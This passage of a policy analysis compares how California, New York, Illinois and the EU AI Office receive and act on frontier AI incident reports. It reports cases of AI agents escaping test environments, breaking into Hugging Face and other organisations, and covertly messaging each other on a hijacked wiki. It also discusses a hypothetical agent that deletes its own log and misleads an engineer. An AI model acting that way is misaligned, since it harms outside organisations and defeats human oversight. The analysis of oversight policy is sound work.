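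At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have decided not to report, and Cal OES has no power to investigate which is true.

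*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had predicted this problem. ARI wrote that, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The break-in became known in a similar way, through a statement from the victim.

Compliance should be easier to check for the risk summaries, because only a few companies have to send them, each on a known schedule. Cal OES can see who is late, and it could tell legislators without revealing what the summaries say. Bauer-Kahan's remark suggests that she still lacked even this information seven months after the law took effect.

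By early September, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. In July, KQED had asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. A state office that receives reports only of injuries, enormous losses and one rather uncertain category of deception cannot count the near misses that usually precede serious harm.

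### Lawsuits, orders and a wider duty to report

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on 22 August that the company wanted the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face. The company stood to gain, since a wider duty would also make its competitors disclose their incidents, but its request is still useful evidence against the claim that broader reporting would be unworkable.

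Wiener argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener has an interest in being right, and no one can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but the audits would at least have given someone outside the company a reason to look.

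On 18 September, Newsom returned to some of these ideas when he asked Cal OES and the state's Government Operations Agency for recommendations by 16 November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He wanted proposals for outside evaluators, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent break-ins, in effect admitting that the existing definition was too narrow.

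Attorney General Rob Bonta separately opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, so the agency that receives incident reports could not compel answers about the incident.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards," Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The allegation concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, not whether it had to report to Cal OES. A suit under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework could cost OpenAI at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of its size.

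State legislators questioned AI executives and outside experts at an October hearing (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). The state published its recommendations on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency developed them in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

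The recommendations would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own rules with state standards and independent testing. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Two of the proposals would directly change Cal OES's work by requiring companies to report more kinds of incident and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story.

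The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. A 48-hour limit alone would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had no clear duty to report. Under a rule that covered any serious loss of control, the reporting period would have started when OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped, which might have been in July, when it traced the attack to its own test. If the rule also covered earlier warning signs, the period might have started in May, when the company first detected irregular activity. A report in May could have given the state a chance to ask questions before the attack.

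A wider rule would also produce far more reports. The governor's statement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. At the upper end of the O'Brien estimate, two dozen reports would cost about $1.9 million to handle, three times the amount the budget proposed for Cal OES. Reports would also arrive sooner, when the developer knew less, so staff would have to follow up on more of them. Without more specialists, Cal OES could go from receiving too few reports to receiving more than it can handle.

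The shutdown power would be even harder to use well. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. An official would have to decide within hours whether the model was really out of control, quite possibly while its developer denied it. A mistaken order could cut off businesses and hospitals that relied on the model, but waiting too long could make the order useless.

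Cal OES is well placed for part of this work because it already leads the state's response to major emergencies and can reach the governor and other agencies quickly. It would need technical advice from people who could check the company's account. Under the recommendations, licensed independent auditors would provide some of that advice. Developers of large AI systems would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, which is a sensible precaution because a company cannot obey a shutdown order if it has not worked out how to do so.

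None of this was law by early December 2026. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", and legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Until one passes, a developer whose agents break into another company without injuring anyone does not have to report the break-in, unless the agents' conduct fits the deception clause.

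## New York's financial services office and the Illinois law

New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as SB 53, so the Hugging Face break-in would be just as hard to classify under it. From 1 January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The office has more power than the body that receives reports under SB 53, because it can charge large developers for its costs and write new rules for them. A few weeks before that date, the state seemed to have announced only one member of the office's staff, a lawyer.

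### How the financial regulator became the recipient

According to the copy on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would instead have had developers report incidents to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, an agency much like Cal OES. The bill would also have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

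Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls her proposed changes a complete rewrite. Legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the bill. On 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which dropped the ban on unsafe deployment and replaced the original recipients with the DFS office.

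The dispute was mainly about how strict the law should be, and the choice of a financial regulator attracted little comment. Hochul said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GovTech, a news site about government technology. That goal explains why New York copied California's definitions, but not why it gave the reports to a different kind of agency. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original bill, appear to have accepted the arrangement, and Bores introduced the amending bill.

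### What the office receives and what it can do

Under the statute's section on incidents, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could extend its deadline by delaying its determination.

If the hypothetical report about a deleted activity log came from a developer covered by the New York law, the three-day reporting period would probably start soon after engineers ruled out a storage fault. The office might therefore receive the report before anyone had repeated the agent's task to see whether it deleted the log again. It would hear about the incident sooner, but with less information. The developer may amend its report when it discovers more, but the act does not require it to.

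New York's reporting form has the same four items as California's. The two laws differ more in what surrounds the form.

| | California (Cal OES) | New York (DFS office) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred |
| Risk summaries, if not every three months | The developer sets another reasonable schedule | The developer proposes a schedule and the office must agree |
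| Where the recipient may send reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any other governmental entity |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule | None in SB 53 | Yes |
| Source of funds | State budget | Charges on large developers |
| First annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum fine in a court case | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

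New York also copied California's 24-hour disclosure requirement for imminent danger, and as in California, it is unclear whether the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads New York's version as requiring both, and the office could confirm that in a rule.

The New York office's biggest advantage over Cal OES is its power to make rules. The amending bill, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lets the office adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". The office could use this power to make developers identify the exact version of the model, report whether other copies are still running, and keep the logs. It could also require them to submit their safety frameworks,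 which the act only requires them to publish.

The office's power to require reports of near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in is less certain. The legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly, and a developer could argue in court that an agency may not widen the definition by rule. The office might instead create a separate category of report, since the clause on additional requirements covers any information that would "facilitate safety and transparency".

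The office and the attorney general divide enforcement. Large developers must give the office a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and three contacts for official inquiries. If a developer fails to file or submits false information, the office can, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". More serious violations, including failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and breaking a published framework, require a case brought by the attorney general.

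As in California, the duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large ones. The office reads the reports but can't punish a company for failing to file one, so it has to persuade the attorney general to sue. The act directs the office to consider passing reports to the attorney general. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce this and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead the unit and was still hiring.

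### What "assess" means in the act

Under the section published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large frontier developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the act, which means they will be charged. GovTech also wrote that the new office "will assess large frontier developers", which sounds as though officials will evaluate the companies or their models. Where the act uses "assess" for judging risk, it refers to the work of developers and of the outside evaluators they hire.

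The act does not give the formula for the shares, so DFS could base them on revenue, the number of models or something else. Unlike Cal OES, the office should be able to pay for specialists without competing with other agencies for state money, whichever formula DFS chooses.

The office must review incident reports, but the act gives it no power to test a model, inspect a company or demand its logs. It can ask questions, and an official with an urgent question can call one of the three named contacts. The act makes these contacts responsible for "receiving inquiries" but does not require them to answer.

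### How ready the office is

Hochul proposed the office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), with a much broader role than reading reports about frontier models. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) quotes her plan for a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", which would coordinate online safety and technology policy across the state. The office may therefore have to divide its attention between frontier AI and matters that produce more complaints, such as children's use of chatbots.

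On 21 September Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. He is well qualified to register companies and write rules, but he would need someone else to judge whether a model had deleted a log by accident. By early December the state did not appear to have named a director or published a headcount or budget for the office.

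DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, but it did not appear to have proposed any rules under the RAISE Act. Rules can take DFS more than a year to propose. After New York passed a law on "buy now, pay later" loans in May 2025, DFS asked for information that July, circulated a draft in February 2026 and made its formal proposal on 15 July, 14 months after the law passed, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026). At the same pace, a formal proposal under the RAISE Act would come in about May 2027. The loan law does not take effect until its rules are final, but the RAISE Act takes effect in January whether or not it has rules. DIGIT will probably have to work with the four-item form for the first months.

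In October, before any formal proposal, Matias and Zhang offered advice on the new law in a memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, which studies how algorithms behave in public use. They called the act an important step but argued that it does not let the state monitor the risks of AI agents, open models or more efficient models. They said a computing threshold cannot account for agents, and favored judging an agent's risk by its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it.

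Matias and Zhang's most worrying example is from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open model may never learn that someone has used it this way. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents as well as those that train the models. They also think the act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

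The criticism of the threshold is sound, but DIGIT can do little about it alone because the threshold is set by statute. It can recommend changes in its annual reports, but the first is not due until 2028. In the meantime, it must accept incident reports from members of the public, so a company that runs someone else's model could report voluntarily. Requiring the whole supply chain to report could produce far more reports than a new office could read.

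New York is also building some technical expertise outside DIGIT. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says the center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers the center can employ. The act doesn't oblige developers to give the center access to their models. Since Binghamton is a state university, DIGIT could probably share a confidential report with the center as another governmental entity. The donations are a good reason to adopt the strong conflict-of-interest rules that Matias and Zhang recommend.

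Political support is stronger than it was a year earlier. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, describes Hochul's interest in emergency shutdown powers as an about-face, since she had weakened the original bill. But the federal government is hostile. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court.

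### The case for and against a financial regulator

DFS already handles incident reports from companies that are reluctant to make them. Its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, gives banks, insurers and other financial firms 72 hours to report certain cyber incidents, and DFS says on its website that it has investigated hundreds. Its staff are used to first reports that are incomplete or defensive, and to asking what the company left out. If DIGIT can borrow some of these staff, it will start with better intake and triage than most new offices have.

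Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the department had also hired its first chief technology officer and planned to handle all its regulatory filings on one platform, DFS Connect, by 2027. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could serve as a secure channel for sharing reports between states. An emergency agency might have to build such a channel.

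DFS also supervises many of the likely victims of an AI cyberattack. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can be a reason to update their risk assessments. If a developer reported that its model had attacked a payment system, DFS would know which firms used similar systems and could tell them to check their defences, but it could not reveal the confidential report. Cal OES has no comparable relationship with the firms at risk.

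These advantages are greatest when a notice is about hacking and money. A bank examiner is no more likely than an emergency planner to know how training shapes a model's behaviour. A cyber investigator would ask who had access to the deleted log, and might spend a week looking for an intruder when the model itself had deleted it. If a notice were about a pathogen, DFS would have to seek help from another department almost immediately.

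The department's experience of supervision is also less useful without the power to license and examine firms, as it does with banks. A frontier developer must file its statement and pay its share to operate lawfully in New York, which is a little like needing a licence, but the act sets no safety test that it must pass before filing. DIGIT's staff also can't examine the developer afterwards to check its account against its records, so they will have to judge it largely by what it chooses to tell them.

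On balance, DFS is a reasonable place for the office, provided that DIGIT uses its fees to hire people who understand models. Adding AI expertise to an agency that already handles confidential reports is easier than developing the habits of handling such reports from scratch. But DIGIT has to hire them before the first serious report arrives, and the state's first choice was a compliance lawyer, which suggests that it gave priority to setting up the legal framework.

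### Illinois and its yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says that the law adds reporting requirements for risks from large developers' models. According to Chip Dispatch, it takes effect at the start of 2027 and has requirements similar to those of California and New York. Chip Dispatch's comparison doesn't specify who receives the reports in Illinois or when they are due, so a developer preparing for January has to find both in the act itself. There is also little public information about the staff who will read the reports.

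The Illinois law differs from California's and New York's mainly in requiring an audit. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes it as an annual, independent, third-party audit of frontier developers' safety practices. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and the final version of New York's RAISE Act has none. Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to add third-party verification to the RAISE Act, and the legislation tracker Smith Moses (2026) lists it as referred to a Senate committee.

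An audit could give a recipient of notices evidence from an outsider who has examined the company, which neither Cal OES nor DIGIT has a right to obtain. An auditor who asked for the year's internal incident records might find a deleted log that nobody had reported. Officials could then begin to tell whether a company that sent no notices had no incidents or had failed to report them. Much depends on details such as whether auditors may see those records and whether the state receives their full findings. An audit is also too slow for an emergency. If an agent deleted its log in February and the auditor arrived in December, other copies of the agent could have been running for ten months.

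## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can demand a developer's records and test its models without waiting for a yearly audit. As a last resort, it can have a model taken off the European market. None of the American or British recipients has all of these powers. However, only about 40 people in the Office work on the safety of the most capable models, and it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

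The Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. Most of its powers formally belong to the Commission, which uses them through the Office. An Office official who is worried about a risk therefore works for the institution that can act on it, unlike an official at CAISI or Cal OES.

### Notices under the AI Act

The AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what California calls a foundation model, and "provider" for its developer. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

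*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of such a model to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A company can usually work out in advance how many operations a training run will take, so the notification may arrive before the model exists. But the provider only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Office does not learn from the notification whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

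The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using a wider set of criteria. It could therefore designate a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold, which Cal OES cannot do. A provider that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

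Article 55, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Providers must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

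The national authorities are less ready than the Office. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had named a single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. A provider that wanted to inform a national authority as well as the Office might have had trouble finding out which one to contact.

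### What the Code of Practice adds

The phrase "without undue delay" leaves plenty of room for argument, and the Code of Practice replaces it with numbers. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and the chapter on safety and security is the work of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter sets the deadline for the first report by the kind of harm:

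| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadlines help the Office triage reports, since one about a failing power grid should arrive well before one about damaged property. Even the shortest deadline is twice the 24 hours that California allows when lives are in imminent danger.

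The reports contain more than the four items on California's form. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, a signatory must give the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report them.

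In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, which should make them easier to compare. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission's guidance also expects providers to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, because signs of trouble are scattered and easily overwritten. The guidance adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm doubts whether that principle will hold in practice, and lawyers at cautious companies may doubt it too.

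Signatories also send the Office their safety framework and a model report before anything goes wrong. The Office receives the full framework, even if the public version leaves things out. According to the law firm BCLP, the model report is due before the company places a model on the market and describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced the model's systemic risks. This report is the closest thing in any of these laws to a compulsory capability notice, although it may arrive only shortly before release. California's officials receive only the company's public summary.

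The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. In the invented report about a deleted activity log, the agent hid its own activity and misled an engineer, but nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no outsider's property was damaged. None of the four deadlines clearly applies, so European officials might never learn of the gap in the log, even though they have the power to demand every log. SB 53's deception clause would cover the same event if the event demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

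The companies that have signed the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Under the Act, Meta must still notify the Commission of a model that meets the threshold, report serious incidents without undue delay and show in some other way that it complies with the rest of Article 55. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which companies that stay outside the Code can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign, but the Office also has to devote more of its limited time to those that refuse.

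### The power to check

A company that declines to answer a follow-up question from the EU AI Office about an incident risks a fine, while one that reports to Cal OES can decline to answer. Christoph describes three escalating powers that the Office has.

*Article 91* of the Act (European Commission edition) lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider has to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must give a deadline and a reason. The Office could use such a request to ask nearly all the questions a specialist would ask about the deleted log, including whether other copies of the agent were still running, as long as it could connect them to one of the provider's duties. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation.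 Those interviews could include the engineer who first noticed the gap, who might provide more information than the report does.

If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office test the model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. UK AISI needs the developer's consent to do any of this with an unreleased model. But consulting the board and writing a reasoned request takes time, so in an emergency UK AISI might still get access first by asking the developer informally.

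The Commission's third power is to make a company change what it does. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and it can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Oddly, the article lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. The Commission could still demand the missing information under Article 91, or punish the failure to report.

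The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. In California, hiding an incident could cost the same company $1 million.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change these powers. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 52 or Articles 91 to 93. The amendment mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

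The Office now has more to do. It enforces the rules on labelling and prohibited practices for AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). ChatGPT is in the first group, so staff who might be reading an incident report about an OpenAI model may also have to deal with complaints about how ChatGPT identifies itself.

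### Staff and outside experts

Published figures for the Office's staff differ, mostly because they cover different groups. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams. Thirty-eight were on the AI safety team, which oversees the most capable models, and 34 worked on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit with the new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had earlier told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit.

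Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity also supports the Office's parent department, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The Office should therefore be able to interpret most notices about hacking without outside help. It is less clear how many of its staff could examine a model for signs of deception or judge whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

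McNeil reported just before enforcement began that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office. Soares describes those posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* likewise gives 2027 as the expected year for about 40 contract posts across the two enforcement units. So the Office began enforcing the Act with the staff it already had.

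The Office has been slow to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that it had recruited some impressive people, including researchers from Oxford and UK AISI and a specialist from Google. But it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December. The Commission announced an adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, only when enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission's fixed pay scales also make it hard to compete with AI companies for specialists.

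A scientific panel of 60 experts supports the Office and first met shortly before enforcement began. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members to have expertise in AI and to be independent of every provider. They give advice and help develop methods for testing models.

The panel can also prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, as reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group but has not been classified that way. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. An alert could be useful when a company has told the Office nothing, because it would give an academic who notices something alarming in a released model an official way to raise it. The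 panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it has no right of its own to a company's records. Its members would have little evidence about models that nobody outside the company can use.

People inside the companies can help to fill that gap. The Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a complaint form for everyone else. It promises to keep what they send confidential. An engineer who thought the deleted log had never reached the authorities could tell the Office directly, and the Office could then ask the company for its records.

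### The first notices and requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after getting its new powers, the Office used them to send formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, had found the Office very cooperative before it sent the requests.

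Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Many of the questions had little to do with catastrophic risk. Virkkunen told Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and that a smaller group, including some developers of the most advanced models, had to describe their safety practices.

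Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked companies how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers could help the office judge whose reports it can trust. The requests were the mildest kind available. A company that ignores one risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission sends a second request.

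In October, Virkkunen linked the requests to that summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and model monitoring. These subjects closely match the August questions, so these may have been the same requests.

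At least two incident notices from OpenAI are known. Euractiv has reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, and in September the Commission confirmed an incident report about the disused German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked that spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents occupied the site for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another.

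Outside researchers discovered the incident, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the Office had detected. OpenAI publicly confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. He would not say when OpenAI had sent its report.

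Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the report was late. If the hijacking counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm, and without either, no deadline clearly applied. Neither the company nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. If the Commission explained this publicly, other developers would know whether to report the next case of this kind, and doing so would take little effort.

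By early December the Office did not appear to have fined a frontier developer, ordered changes to a model or announced an evaluation under Article 92.

### Models that are not on the market

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written by Küsters for the German think tank cep, says the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules for that reason. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, which supports this view.

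The text also gives some support to the opposite view. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use, which they could hardly do if the Act covered nothing before release. Article 52 can require a notification while a model is still in training. Stan also reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the attack. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could hardly argue that its duties for that model lapsed whenever its engineers tested it again. But these arguments rest on inference, whereas the exemption is explicit. OpenAI's decision to notify the EU does not settle the question, since a careful company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

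The answer matters most for models that a company keeps for its own use. Large developers have to send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from such models. If the European exemption covers models used inside the company, staff in the two posts proposed for Cal OES would have information that the AI Office has no right to receive. The Office would have to rely on whistleblowers, voluntary reports and whatever developers disclose about internal use in their frameworks.

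### Whether the Office is too small for its powers

Since well before enforcement began, critics have complained that the Office is too small. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced and notes that the pool of outside evaluators who could examine a frontier model is even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two enforcement teams had a total of 72 people in July 2026. Even if the EU's budget pays for all 38 new posts, the teams will be 50 people short of that recommendation.

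Some critics worry more about pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's methods did not suit a fast-moving field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks and a New York Times investigation that found limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

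In reply to its critics, the Commission points to the 145 people in the whole Office, the technical backgrounds of its safety staff, the new adviser and the 60 experts on the panel. It also says it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which takes less work than formal investigations. Virkkunen said in August that some companies had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. But the Commission also said it needed the 38 posts to carry out its new enforcement tasks efficiently, which concedes part of the critics' case.

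The safety team's 38 staff are a better measure of the Office's capacity than its total of 145, which includes people who promote AI in European industry and have no part in supervising frontier models. Whether 38 is enough depends on the task. If the team concentrated on Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, it would have nearly five people for each, though other companies have signed the Code too. That would be enough to read model reports and ask hard questions about them, especially since the work of answering falls on the company. It would also give the Office many more specialists for each large developer than Cal OES or the New York office is likely to have soon.

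UK AISI has over a hundred technical staff whose main job is testing models. The EU AI Office's legal right to source code does not make testing any quicker. If the Office opened evaluations of three developers at once, it would probably have to hire outside experts or neglect the rest. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which urged the Commission to use its powers early, concludes that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

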